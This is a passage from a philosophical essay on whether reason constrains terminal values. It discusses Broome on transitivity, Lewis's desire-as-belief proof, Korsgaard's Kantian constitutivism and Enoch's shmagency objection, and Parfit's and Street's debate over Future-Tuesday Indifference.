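home, having refused Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home, having refused mountaineering

This ranking is not circular. But Broome points out that anyone can use this defence. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can always say that choosing A over B is a different outcome from choosing A over C. If we describe every outcome by what the person turned down to get it, each outcome comes up in only one choice. Transitivity applies only when the same outcome comes up in at least two choices, so it would never rule anything out.

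Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives a sillier case. Herb buys shares only to make money. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the thought of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. If Maurice can count "home" as two different outcomes depending on the alternative, it seems Herb can do the same with "Fiat".

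Broome considers two ways to stop this. We could refuse to count outcomes as different unless they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could let people describe outcomes as finely as they like, but require them to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. In both cases we have to say that some preferences are irrational in themselves, which Humeans deny. Broome concludes that moderate Humeans must either stop being Humeans or become extreme ones, who accept that reason doesn't constrain people's choices at all.

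James Dreier offered a Humean reply in *Rational preference* (1996). He thinks we can ask Maurice about choices he could never face. For example, would he rather stay at home than go mountaineering if staying at home weren't cowardly? If his explanation is sincere, he should say yes, because then his ranking is transitive even when we include imaginary choices. If he says no, or has never cared about cowardice, his preferences are irrational. This test uses only Maurice's own attitudes, so it requires no view about what he should care about.

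In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) objects that some reasonable people would fail the test. Mauricette has the same circular preferences as Maurice. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she likes Rome even more than the mountains. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she gets homesick, so she prefers home to Rome. She would still choose the mountains if asked Dreier's question about home and the mountains. Dreier could reply that we should ask her about Rome, since she treats it as two different outcomes depending on whether she could have stayed at home. Mamou thinks this would make the test too demanding, because people would have to examine a great many imaginary choices before they could call themselves rational.

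Mamou replies that decision theory applies only once we have a description that includes everything the person cares about. If cowardice matters to Maurice, the description with three outcomes is incomplete, and if it doesn't, his preferences are inconsistent. Either way, he can't switch descriptions whenever it suits him. Filipović answers that Herb could pass Dreier's test in the same way. It matters to Herb which shares are on offer together, so his preferences would also be transitive under a complete description.

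But Filipović also says that Herb's only aim is a higher return. Turning down Volkswagen doesn't change what Fiat shares will earn, so that aim gives him no reason to distinguish between the two ways of buying Fiat. His preferences are therefore circular. If he cared for its own sake about which shares he had turned down, he would be as strange as the grass counter, but just as consistent. So a Humean can distinguish Maurice from a Herb who wants only money by what each cares about, without saying what anyone ought to care about.

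This defence of moderate Humeanism seems to work, but it implies that any pattern of choices would be consistent for someone with the right concerns. We can therefore no longer show that someone is inconsistent just by watching what they choose. So Broome's argument succeeds against people who think that preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice, as some economists do. It is less successful against Humeans who think that people have desires that their choices may not fully reveal.

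Broome's alternative also has difficulties. Filipović imagines Maurice at home watching a documentary about mountains, and feeling silly because he has just refused to climb one. If cowardice is a good enough reason to treat "home" as two different outcomes, we have to decide whether feeling silly is too. That requires a theory of what is worth caring about, which the rules of consistency don't provide. Filipović would rather stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity is required in some kinds of decision but not in others.

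### Lewis's proof about desire and goodness

David Lewis, a Humean, used decision theory to argue against the view that rational people want things exactly as much as they believe them to be good. If that view were true, an argument that changed a rational person's beliefs about what is good would also change what they wanted. Lewis's *Desire as belief* (1988) and its 1996 sequel try to show that no rational person could keep their desires and beliefs matched in this way.

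Ann's plan to move abroad has already shown the problem in one case. To state it generally, let A be the proposition that Ann moves, and let A° be the proposition that moving would be good. C(A°) is the probability she gives to A°, and V(A) is how much she wants to move, on a scale from 0 to 1. The view says:

V(A) = C(A°)

Lewis assumes that learning that A is true doesn't change V(A). But if the equation still holds after Ann learns that she will move, V(A) must then equal C(A°|A), the probability that moving is good given that she moves. It follows that:

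C(A°|A) = C(A°)

This means A and A° are probabilistically independent, so Ann learns nothing about whether moving is good from finding out that she will move. The original equation is supposed to hold for every rational person, whatever they believe, so A and A° would have to be independent under every rational assignment of probabilities.

In Ann's case they start out independent, each at 1/2, but stop being independent when she learns that at least one of them is true:

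| Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| She moves, and moving is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She moves, and moving isn't good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She stays, and moving would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She stays, and moving wouldn't have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

A and A° now each have a probability of 2/3. If they were still independent, the probability that both are true would be 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, but it is 1/3. Ann has followed the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, so Lewis concludes that the equation is false.

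Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, reply that the proof mixes facts with values. They describe a person whose beliefs about what is good never change when they learn a fact. If the equation covers only factual propositions, and the person learns only facts, A and A° stay independent and the contradiction doesn't arise. Ann's evidence that "I will move, or moving would be good" is partly about value, so it falls outside the model.

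But people do seem to learn about values from facts. If Ann trusts her sister's judgement, her sister's approval of the move is some evidence that it would be good. When facts and values are linked, Bradley and List would give up Lewis's assumption that learning A leaves V(A) unchanged. Someone who has always been better at the high jump than at sprinting may hope that athletic ability depends mostly on jumping. If they learn that they are about to run a very fast 100 metres, they may start to hope that it depends on sprinting.

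In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) reject that assumption altogether. They argue that in the version of decision theory Lewis used, a proposition's value is how welcome the news of it would be. Someone almost certain that they will survive the day won't be very excited to hear it, and once they are certain, it isn't news.

They don't think this saves the simple equation, though. Suppose two friends fall overboard, and someone is 95 per cent sure that saving either one would be good. According to the equation, that person wants each rescue to degree 0.95. The person may reasonably want to save both friends about twice as much as to save one, but the equation would then require a probability of about 1.9 that saving both would be good, and no probability is higher than 1.

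The equation fails here because it treats goodness as all or nothing. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that a rational person wants things in proportion to how good they expect them to be. If Ann thinks moving has an even chance of being good to degree 10 or 2, she should want it to degree 6. Broome thinks this is consistent with decision theory and that both Humeans and their opponents should accept it. A Humean could take "good" to mean whatever would satisfy the person's own considered desires. Ann's desires would then match her beliefs about what is good, but reason wouldn't have given her any ends.

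Hájek and Pettit get around the proof by holding that the claim Ann is assessing changes as she learns. Their approach also lets "good" depend on the person, so "moving is good" might mean "I approve of moving". Lewis thought this was too easy, because it abandons the idea that things are objectively good. It also means that if Ann calls the move good and her brother denies it, they aren't contradicting each other. Hájek and Pettit answer that the two can still have something to discuss if they assume that their minds work alike, since the difference suggests that one of them has made a mistake. Their approach is more convincing for "right" than for "good", because the right treatment for a doctor to give may well depend on the doctor's evidence, and so change when a test result comes in.

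The reply that matters most for terminal values is Price's *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989), which changes the equation to V(A) = C(A°|A). Ann now wants to move as strongly as she believes that moving is good, given that she moves. In the table, this conditional credence is 1/2 before she learns anything and (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2 afterwards, so the contradiction disappears.

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reconstructs Lewis's answer. Lewis argued that Price's equation amounts to V(A) = C(G|A), where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. On this view, rational people who start with the same probabilities and get the same evidence must all want the same things. Lewis called this view "comparatively simple and unproblematic" and didn't try to refute it. He objected only that he had been attacking a different view, one that allows such people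 to want different things. Campbell doubts that Price's equation requires such people to want the same things, because each person could have their own version of G.

Reason would settle terminal values on the view that Lewis did not refute. If there were a single G, and rationality required everyone to want things to the extent that they made G likely, the grass counter would be irrational unless counting grass was part of what G described. Decision theory is compatible with this view, but it can't establish what G is or why a rational person would have to want it.

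## The Kantian argument that having any end commits a person to certain ends

Most modern Humeans accept one rule of practical reason, which is to take the means to your ends. The rule doesn't specify which ends to have. Followers of Kant argue that accepting it still commits a person to more, because the rule can't bind anyone unless some ends are worth pursuing, and anyone who pursues an end must value human beings for their own sake.

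### What the means-end rule depends on

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant writes that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means that are in their power. He thought this rule needed little explanation. Willing an end is more than wanting it. Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, describes it as setting oneself to cause the end. People can want to be healthy for years without doing anything about it. But if exercise is the only way to get healthy, someone who sets out to get healthy has set out to exercise. Whether a person has to exercise depends on their ends, but the rule applies to every rational being, whatever their ends are.

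This doesn't explain why the rule has any authority. In an essay first published in 1997, Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argues that Humeans can't explain it. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A rule can guide people only if they could break it.
2. If a person's end is whatever they want most, and their actions show what they want most, nobody can break the means-end rule. Anyone who doesn't take the means must have wanted something else more.
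3. So an end must be something a person has committed themselves to, and can fail to pursue while still committed.
4. A commitment can demand something of a person only if they think it gives them a reason. Otherwise they can drop it as soon as the means become unpleasant.
5. So the means-end rule binds people only if they can say of some ends that there are reasons for them.

The woman from earlier intends to go to medical school but doesn't intend to sit the entrance exam. On the theory in step 2, she has shown that she prefers a free afternoon to a medical career, so we can't criticise her. We can say she is failing at something only if we also say she is still committed to medicine.

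Korsgaard concludes that no one has to take the means to their ends unless reason also requires some ends, which is a stronger claim than step 5. But she also says that a person doesn't strictly need a further reason for an end, as long as they treat their own willing of it as giving it some authority. A man who thinks learning the cello is worthwhile just because he has decided to do it would meet that condition, even if reason required no end of everyone. So the argument shows at most that people must regard their ends as worth pursuing.

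Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, doubts that people must think an end worth pursuing for reason to require them to take the necessary means to it. People can be clever in pursuing things they think they shouldn't pursue. Someone who reads a mystery novel when they think they should be working may still sensibly get up to find their glasses. Wallace traces the requirement to consistency among beliefs instead. To intend to go to medical school, an applicant must think it possible that she will go. But if she believes she can get in only by intending to sit the exam, and knows that she doesn't intend to, her beliefs conflict. This explanation works equally well for good, bad and pointless ends, but it assumes that people know what they intend. If the applicant wrongly thinks that she intends to sit the exam, her beliefs are consistent, though something still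 seems to have gone wrong.

### Dreier's tortoise

A Humean might say that people ought to take the means to their ends because they want to achieve those ends efficiently, or want to be rational. James Dreier argued in 1997 that no desire could explain this rule, and he borrowed the argument from a puzzle about logic.

In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), a tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. But it won't accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles persuades it to accept another premise, that if the first two claims are true then the conclusion is true. The tortoise still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles could go on adding premises forever without changing this, because the tortoise accepts premises but doesn't make inferences from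 them.

Now suppose that wanting something never leads the medical school applicant to take the means to it. We give her a new desire, to take the means to her ends. Sitting the exam would satisfy this desire too, but she still wouldn't sit it, because the new desire would have no more effect than the old one. A third desire, to satisfy the second, would fail in the same way.

Dreier concluded that even a Humean must accept one rule, the means-end rule, whose authority doesn't come from desire. He didn't think this helped Kant much. He argued that a person couldn't have reasons to do anything without that rule. A person who ignores morality can still reason about how to rob a bank, and Dreier saw no sign that moral rules were also necessary for having reasons.

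Brunero (2005) rejects Dreier's explanation of the regress, along with a similar one by Peter Railton. In his view, following the means-end rule means being committed to combining one's ends with the means to them, and that commitment can't itself be one of the things combined. This explains why adding desires doesn't help, but it doesn't support the claim that the means-end rule is the only rule. Engel (1998), in *La logique peut-elle mouvoir l'esprit?*, takes Hume's side on a different point, arguing that no rule of logic or conduct can move a mind by itself. But a rule can apply to someone it doesn't move, just as the Tortoise is wrong about the triangle even though logic doesn't move him to accept the conclusion.

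The regress seems to show that the means-end rule can't be based on a desire. Finlay adds in *Against All Reason?* that even if everyone desired to take the means, that would be a contingent fact about human beings, while the rule is supposed to hold for any rational being. The same puzzle is a problem for value realists who say that the rule is simply a truth about reasons. The applicant could believe this truth and still not apply it, and Korsgaard thinks that realists can't explain what would get her to apply it.

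### Replies to the argument about means

Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, defends the Humean by accepting that the rule has no further foundation. He compares Korsgaard's charge to a scene in *The Little Prince*, where a king boasts that everyone obeys him. They do, because he orders only what would happen anyway, such as a sunset at the time given in his almanac.

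Hubin agrees that a theory of rationality would be equally useless if it defined people's preferences by what they choose. But he thinks Humeans should reject that definition, and he doubts Hume accepted it. Hume says that people sometimes choose means that won't achieve their ends, so he can't have thought their actions always reveal their ends. This is a good point about Hume, but Hume's examples are of people who are mistaken about the means, while Korsgaard's problem concerns people who know the means and don't take them.

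Hubin also denies that a reason to take the means must come from a reason to have the end. On his view, a person's reasons depend on what they value, and the Humean doesn't have to show that they had a reason to value it. This seems fair, because every account of why people have reasons stops somewhere. Kantians stop at the rational will, and they need to show that it is a better place to stop than what a person values.

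Finlay takes the more radical view that there is no means-end rule at all. He thinks a command of reason must be one that people can break and can reasonably be expected to obey. Suppose a man wants to give his wife a sapphire ring and can get one only by stealing it. Demanding that he steal it would be unreasonable, so the rule should allow him to give up the end. But even a rule to "take the means or stop wanting the end" would be too demanding, because someone who believes that world peace could come only from slaughtering half the population shouldn't have to stop wanting peace.

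We could avoid this by applying the rule only to ends that people are actually pursuing. But then it is hard to see how anyone could break the rule, since a person who refuses to take the only means no longer seems to be pursuing the end. Finlay concludes that no version of the rule passes both tests. Some Kantians say that if there is a means-end rule, there must be other rules of reason too. Finlay can agree and conclude that there is no means-end rule.

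His conclusion depends on whether people can intend an end while knowingly refusing the means, and it seems that they can. A man who has found a lump may firmly intend to get it checked, know that he must phone before the clinic closes, and still sit by the phone without calling until it closes. It seems forced to say that he had dropped the end or didn't really believe he had to phone. But Finlay's example of the ring does weaken step 4 of Korsgaard's argument. She objects that without reasons for our ends, we could drop them whenever we liked. That is no objection if the rule lets people drop their ends. The rule only forbids keeping an end while refusing the means, and it can forbid this whether or not the end is any good.

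In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) distinguishes having an end from having a reason. A would-be murderer can't give himself a reason to poison his victim just by deciding to kill him. Annabel, who cares only about her career, still has a reason to buy food for her two-year-old, although feeding him isn't one of her ends. Raz therefore argues that reasons for taking means come from the value of what those means lead to. He accepts that a murderer who doesn't take the means to his end is irrational, but denies that this involves a special kind of rationality with its own kind of reasons.

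Raz thus agrees with Korsgaard that a worthless end gives nobody a reason, but he argues from value realism rather than from Kant. Sylvan writes in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* that later philosophers came to see Raz's objections as part of a wider question about whether people have any reason to be coherent.

The distinction between coherence and reasons also helps with a case from G. A. Cohen, in which a Mafioso has decided to kill someone and so seems committed to the means. Kong (2012), in *The Normative Source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives*, objects that Korsgaard builds moral demands into the means-end rule to avoid this result. Kong thinks it is better to keep moral demands separate from the rule, as Kant did, so that we can criticise a plan on moral grounds even when it is perfectly good as a plan. Korsgaard accepts that she departs from Kant, but thinks he was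 mistaken about the rule. But if the Mafioso forgets to load his gun, we can say both that he has failed by the standards of his own plan and that he had no reason to load it.

Elijah Millgram raises a more worrying objection. In his reading, Korsgaard places the Humean, who accepts only the means-end rule, between the Kantian, who accepts more rules of practical reason, and the practical nihilist, who accepts none. She argues that the Humean position is unstable, because any argument that takes us from nihilism to the means-end rule can also take us on to Kant, and the nihilist can use any Humean argument against Kant to reject the means-end rule. Korsgaard infers that we should side with Kant, because she assumes that nobody could live as a nihilist. In *Practical Nihilism*, Millgram argues that nihilism is a real option. If he is right, her argument is incomplete.

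His evidence is that people are very bad at choosing means. For centuries, doctors who badly wanted to cure their patients used treatments that didn't work, and hardly anyone checked. More recently, surgeons often injected cement into fractured bones in the spine, and many specialists kept doing it after two careful studies found that it worked no better than a placebo. Some philosophers think that rules of inference are justified by how well they fit the inferences people make and accept. But if our practical inferences are mostly bad, they can't justify any rules.

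But this evidence seems to depend on the rule it is meant to undermine. We call the old treatments failures because doctors wanted to cure people and the treatments were poor means of doing so. Millgram's examples show that people often break the means-end rule or don't care enough about it, but the rule could still be correct. Still, he is right that Korsgaard's argument, even if it shows that the Humean position is unstable, wouldn't establish Kant's.

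### From choosing an end to valuing the chooser

That argument begins with a difference between people and other animals. When an animal wants something, it goes after it. A person can notice the desire, step back from it and ask whether it is a reason to act. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard combines this idea with an argument she finds in Kant's *Groundwork*:

1. A person who reflects can act on a desire only by treating what they want as worth pursuing.
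2. The things people want aren't worth pursuing in themselves. They matter because they matter to someone.
3. So a person who treats them as worth pursuing must treat their own capacity to set ends as important. Kant calls this capacity "humanity".
4. So anyone who acts for reasons must value their own humanity for its own sake.

Korsgaard also puts this in terms of "practical identities", descriptions under which people value themselves, such as being a parent or a citizen. Mara, the surgeon from earlier, gets up at four in the morning because she is a surgeon and a patient needs her. If she asks why being a surgeon should matter to her, she may answer that it is her life's work, or that she is her father's daughter. She could reject either identity, but she needs some identity to have a reason to do one thing rather than another. That need comes from being human, so Korsgaard thinks that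 if Mara takes any identity seriously, she must value being human.

The need to act on some principle doesn't establish this conclusion by itself. Korsgaard admits that an egoist follows a principle, as does a person who acts on whatever desire comes along. She therefore separates what she calls the categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles they could will as laws, from the moral law, which covers all rational beings. She needs the further argument about humanity to reach the moral law.

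A value realist will reject step 2. Pain, for example, seems bad whether or not anyone has chosen to avoid it, so a chain of reasons could end with pain and never reach the person's humanity. Korsgaard answers that pain hurts largely because we fight it, which is why lying down or taking a tranquillizer can help without changing the sensation. She thinks pain is the perception of a reason to change one's condition. But this seems to help the realist, because if an injured animal perceives a reason, the reason must already be there, even though the animal hasn't chosen any ends.

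Step 3 is also doubtful, because something can give a property to other things without having it. A judge can make a contract void without being void. Even if Mara's choices make her career worth pursuing, it doesn't follow that she is valuable. Langton (2007) raises a related problem about Maria von Herbert, who wrote to Kant in despair in 1791. If people's value depended on their valuing themselves, someone who stopped valuing herself would lose her value just when it was most important for others to recognise it. Korsgaard can reply that Maria still valued her own humanity in every choice she made, including the choice to write, but then it is hard to say what Maria had lost.

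Even if the argument works, it shows only that people must value their humanity to act for reasons, not that humanity has value. Korsgaard treats these conclusions as nearly the same because she thinks nothing has value apart from what people must endorse when they reflect. Sharon Street agrees that value depends on people's attitudes, but denies that valuing something commits a person to any particular value.

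### Other people's humanity

So far the argument concerns only a person's own humanity. It can be extended to other people by appealing to consistency. If Mara's humanity makes her ends worth pursuing, then her patient's humanity must make the patient's ends worth pursuing too, since there is no relevant difference between them.

An egoist can accept this and deny that it has moral consequences. Each person's humanity gives that person reasons, but Mara might have no reason to care about the patient's humanity. Korsgaard accepts this objection. She says that consistency doesn't force people to share each other's reasons, and that if it did, Mara would owe it to herself, rather than to the patient, to treat the patient well.

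Her own argument is that reasons are not private to begin with. It draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that nobody could have a language that only they could understand. If a word meant only "whatever sensation makes me want to say this word", its user could never get it wrong, so the word would mean nothing. Korsgaard thinks that reasons are like meanings. When a student asks to see a teacher, and they settle on three o'clock the next day, they are reasoning together, not announcing private decisions that happen to match. And if someone being tormented asks "How would you like it if someone did that to you?", the tormentor will realise that they would resent it and would think that whoever was doing it ought to stop. If they would think this just because they are a person, they have to think that they ought to stop tormenting their victim, who is a person too.

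The comparison with language doesn't seem strong enough to show that one person's reasons must also be reasons for others. Wittgenstein's argument shows at most that other people must be able to understand a person's reasons. A chess player can understand why an opponent wants to move a bishop and still have no reason to help. The egoist's reasons are public in this sense but are still reasons only for the egoist.

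The question to the tormentor has more force, because most people who are badly treated don't just dislike it but also think the people mistreating them have a reason to stop. Anyone who thinks this about their own case needs to explain why it isn't true of everyone's. A thorough egoist can escape the argument by never resenting anything and seeing an attacker as they would see bad weather. Few people could live like that, but those who could wouldn't be contradicting themselves. So the argument shows that most people are already committed to more than egoism, but not that every rational being is.

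If the argument succeeded, it would settle few terminal values. Kant thought that only two ends are obligatory, one's own perfection and the happiness of others (Herman 2007). These ends would give Mara a reason to care about her patients, but leave her free to become a teacher instead. They would also give a person reason not to spend a whole life counting grass, without forbidding it as a hobby.

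### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard's argument is a form of constitutivism, the view that rules for action can be derived from what action is. A house, for example, is for shelter, so someone who puts up walls without caring whether they keep out the weather isn't really building a house. Korsgaard thinks action has similar standards. She argues that to act is to make oneself the cause of something, and that a person can do this only by following both the means-end rule and the categorical imperative. If so, nobody could sensibly ask why they should follow them, because everyone who acts is already trying to.

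Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objects that we can still ask why anyone should be an agent. He imagines a "shmagent", who does much the same things as an agent but doesn't aim at whatever action supposedly requires. If told that this doesn't count as acting, the shmagent is happy to do something very similar instead. A person who moves chess pieces without trying to checkmate may not be playing chess, but that is a criticism only if they had a reason to play chess. Similarly, Enoch thinks the standards of agency matter only if there is a reason to be an agent, and that reason would have to come from somewhere other than agency.

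Constitutivists usually reply that agency isn't optional in the way that chess is. Someone can stop playing chess and then consider whether to start again, but anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already exercising agency, because they are weighing reasons and deciding what to do.

This reply shows that the question is odd, but it doesn't give the standards authority. Someone locked in a room and made to play chess for the rest of their life can't stop playing, but may still see no reason to try to win. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers on both sides are wrong about where agency's authority comes from, and that Enoch's objection is weaker than it looks. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* makes the simpler point that agents could have reasons because of what agency is, even if there were no reason to be an agent. Similarly, someone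 who had no reason to move to a country may have a reason to learn the local language once there.

Enoch's demand for a reason to be an agent may therefore be too strong. But constitutivists still have to show that the agency people can't escape requires valuing humanity. Anyone who asks questions and makes plans is an agent in a minimal sense, and perhaps can't avoid the means-end rule. The Mafioso is an agent in this sense, since he deliberates, carries out his plans and can explain why he did each thing. If Korsgaard says that he isn't fully acting because he doesn't value his victim's humanity, he can ask why he should want to act fully, and asking that requires only the minimal agency he already has.

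## Whether some ends are irrational in themselves

Value realists criticise people like the Mafioso more directly than Kantians do, by arguing that some things aren't worth wanting, however consistently a person wants them. As evidence, they describe imaginary people who meet every standard Humeans accept but still seem mistaken.

### Tuesdays, grass, radios and suffering

Derek Parfit's best-known example, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is a man with "Future-Tuesday Indifference". He cares equally about the quality of his experiences in every part of his future except Tuesdays. During a Tuesday, he minds pain as much as anyone does. But he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, so he would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that Tuesday's operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only a name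 in a calendar. Parfit uses the example to challenge Hume's claim that a preference can be unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief.

Parfit thought that most people make a milder version of the same mistake when they put off an ordeal even though they know the delay will make it worse. The pain will still be theirs, and postponing it won't make it hurt less.

A Humean might answer that the man is inconsistent. On Monday he would pay to swap a mild operation on Wednesday for an agonising one on Tuesday, and on Tuesday morning he would pay to swap back. But his preferences conflict only over time, and are consistent at any one moment. We could also remove the conflict by supposing that he remains indifferent to the pain when Tuesday comes.

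John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) describes an intelligent man who supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee, and whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. Critics use the grass counter against the Humean idea that whatever a person coherently wants for its own sake is worth that person's while. Rawls himself accepted that counting grass was good for the man if this was really his nature and nothing could change it, though he thought we would first suspect that the man was neurotic and had perhaps taken up grass to avoid people. By itself, the case is weak evidence that some ends are irrational in themselves, because many people who would pity the grass counter wouldn't call him irrational.

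Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. The man has no further purpose, such as hearing music or the news or breaking the silence. If a desire is just a disposition to bring something about, he wants radios to be on for its own sake. Quinn thought this gave the man no reason to turn one on, so he denied that desires of this kind supply reasons. Quinn seems right, but a Humean can give up that theory of desire and keep the rest of the Humean view. People who want something usually enjoy the thought of it or see something in its favour, and the radio man does neither. If we add that silent radios distress him, he becomes much more like the grass counter.

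Allan Gibbard imagines a perfectly coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor notorious for cruelty, who aims only to make other people suffer. He knows exactly what suffering is like, and no amount of reflection would change his mind. Realists use this example to argue against the view that a person's reasons depend only on their own attitudes. If that view is true, Caligula has good reason to torture people and none to stop. A Humean who accepts it can hate him and lock him up, but can't say he has overlooked anything. Michael Smith would deny that such a person is possible, because he expects all fully rational people to end up with the same desires.

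### The agony argument

Many Humeans are willing to say that Caligula has no reason to be moral. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit therefore built an argument on something much harder to deny, which is that people have reason to avoid agony. He called his target subjectivism, meaning theories like Williams's that derive all of a person's reasons from their present motives. The argument runs:

1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony.
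2. On a subjective theory, a person has this reason only if avoiding the agony would serve a desire they have now, or would have now after ideal deliberation.
3. Someone could deliberate ideally and still have no such desire.
4. So on a subjective theory, that person has no reason to avoid future agony.
5. So subjective theories are false.

Parfit needed the agony to be in the future. Sobel (2011) explains in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* that Parfit didn't think any sensation is bad in itself. He thought that having a sensation one dislikes is bad, and that people have no reason to like or dislike their sensations. Anyone in agony now therefore dislikes it, and a subjectivist can say that this dislike gives them a reason to make it stop. But nobody can yet dislike next year's pain, so a person can know that they will hate it and still not care about it today.

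Smith tried to block the third step. He argued that someone who cares about all future agony except agony on Tuesdays draws an arbitrary line, so their desires are less unified than they could be, and ideal deliberation would correct this. Parfit answered that a line is arbitrary only if there is no reason to draw it there. To call this line arbitrary, Smith has to say that people have a reason to mind an ordeal less if it is less painful, but not if it falls on a particular day. Subjectivists deny that facts about an ordeal can give people reasons of this kind.

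Sobel thinks that subjectivists can instead add a principle that gives people reasons now based on the reasons they will have later. If a patient will have a reason on Friday to be free of agony, then she has a reason on Monday to arrange for the anaesthetic. The principle requires only that people take account now of what they will care about later, without specifying what they should care about. Parfit might object that this restricts what people may end up wanting, and so is more than a rule about how to deliberate. Sobel replies that transitivity also restricts what people may end up wanting, and everyone allows subjectivists to require transitivity. If accepting the principle still disqualifies them from being subjectivists, he would tell them to keep it and stop calling themselves subjectivists.

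This reply works against the agony argument, but its principle requires people to care about their own future concerns whether or not they care about them now, and a strict Humean would deny that reason can require this. The principle also needs limits, because otherwise someone who expects to become cruel would have a reason today to help their future self torture people. Sobel sets such cases aside as difficult. So Parfit's argument seems to refute theories that base reasons on present desires, but not theories that base them on what a person wants over a whole life.

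A few philosophers question the first step. In *Attitudes to suffering*, which compares Parfit with Nietzsche, Janaway argues that people have reason to want suffering when they can give it meaning through growth, so suffering as such has no fixed value. Parfit could accept that a person should sometimes choose to suffer, because he needs only the weaker claim that agony always counts against an option to some degree, which is hard to reject.

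### Imagining the man properly

Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) argues that people with this indifference look irrational mainly because philosophers describe them too briefly. If we imagine one in full and make sure he is coherent, it becomes much less certain that he is irrational.

Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) summarises and criticises Street's argument. Street distinguishes two versions of the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. In the first, his preferences change at midnight, so on Monday he makes plans against his Tuesday self that he will try to undo on Tuesday. That is strange, but it is more like a conflict between two people than a single irrational preference. In the second, the man, named Indy, doesn't mind Tuesday pain even on Tuesdays, perhaps because his species evolved with a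 weekly cycle. On Tuesdays he feels pain without distress, as a Buddhist monk might feel hot coals. He doesn't really suffer from it, so it seems sensible for him to book his operations for Tuesdays.

Chappell replies that Indy's preference follows a real difference in how pain affects him, rather than indifference to Tuesdays as such. If he were shut in a dungeon with no calendar, he could notice one morning that pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it was Tuesday. To test for indifference to Tuesdays, we have to make pain affect him on Tuesday as it does on other days. Suppose Indy must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, when a machine will make him believe it is Wednesday so that he feels its full horror. Choosing Wednesday would show that he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, and he would no longer look sensible if he chose Tuesday.

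This seems to show that Indy is the wrong example, but Street's general point partly survives. She can say that someone who really would choose Tuesday is so unlike us that our sense that he is irrational is a poor guide. Chappell would say that we need to know only how bad the suffering will be.

### Reasons from a valuer's point of view

Street's defence of Indy rests on a view she calls constructivism. *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* summarises it as the view that whether something is a reason for a person depends on that person's normative point of view. In one version, described by Street (2006) in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, a fact is a reason for someone to act if they would judge it to be one in reflective equilibrium, that is, once they had adjusted their value judgements to fit each other and the facts.

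People can therefore be wrong about their reasons. A man who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment is mistaken if that judgement wouldn't survive comparison with everything else he values. But on Street's view, no standard outside all his attitudes could make the whole set wrong. She also rejects Korsgaard's claim that anyone who values anything must value humanity. So a fully coherent grass counter has reason to count grass, and a fully coherent Caligula has reason to torture. The radio man may have no reason to turn on radios, because he sees nothing in favour of doing so.

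The view has trouble with people whose judgements stay in conflict. Suppose Mara, the surgeon choosing between posts, judges both that she should work near her father and that she shouldn't, and reflection doesn't resolve this. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* argues that constructivists must then deny that she has a reason for any of her options, which is hard to believe.

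### How realists think people learn what matters

Nobody can see or measure the truths about value that realists believe in, so most realists say people know them by intuition. An intuition in this sense is a judgement that seems true once a person understands it, without being inferred from anything else. Many people accept by intuition that if one thing is taller than a second, and the second taller than a third, the first is taller than the third. Parfit thought the reason to avoid agony was equally clear.

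Intuitions sometimes conflict, and some are only prejudices, so realists also adjust principles and particular judgements to fit each other. For example, a woman may judge that pain on a Tuesday matters as much as pain on a Wednesday, and explain this by the principle that the date of a pain makes no difference. But she has also put off some dental work for six months, knowing that the delay will make it hurt more, and thought this reasonable. Her principle counts against the delay. She can look for a relevant difference between a pain's being on a Tuesday and its being far in the future, or she can decide that she was wrong to care less about distant pain, in which case reasoning has changed her view of what is worth caring about for its own sake.

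Street recommends much the same procedure. Realists think the judgements that survive it are evidence of a truth that would hold anyway, whereas Street thinks surviving it makes them true.

The procedure tests values only against other values and ordinary facts, so the result depends on where a person starts. Caligula could follow it carefully and become even more committed to cruelty. Some realists identify goodness with a natural property, as chemists identify water with H₂O, but they too rely on their existing judgements to work out which property it is. All of them have to explain why anyone should trust the judgements they start with.

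### The Darwinian dilemma

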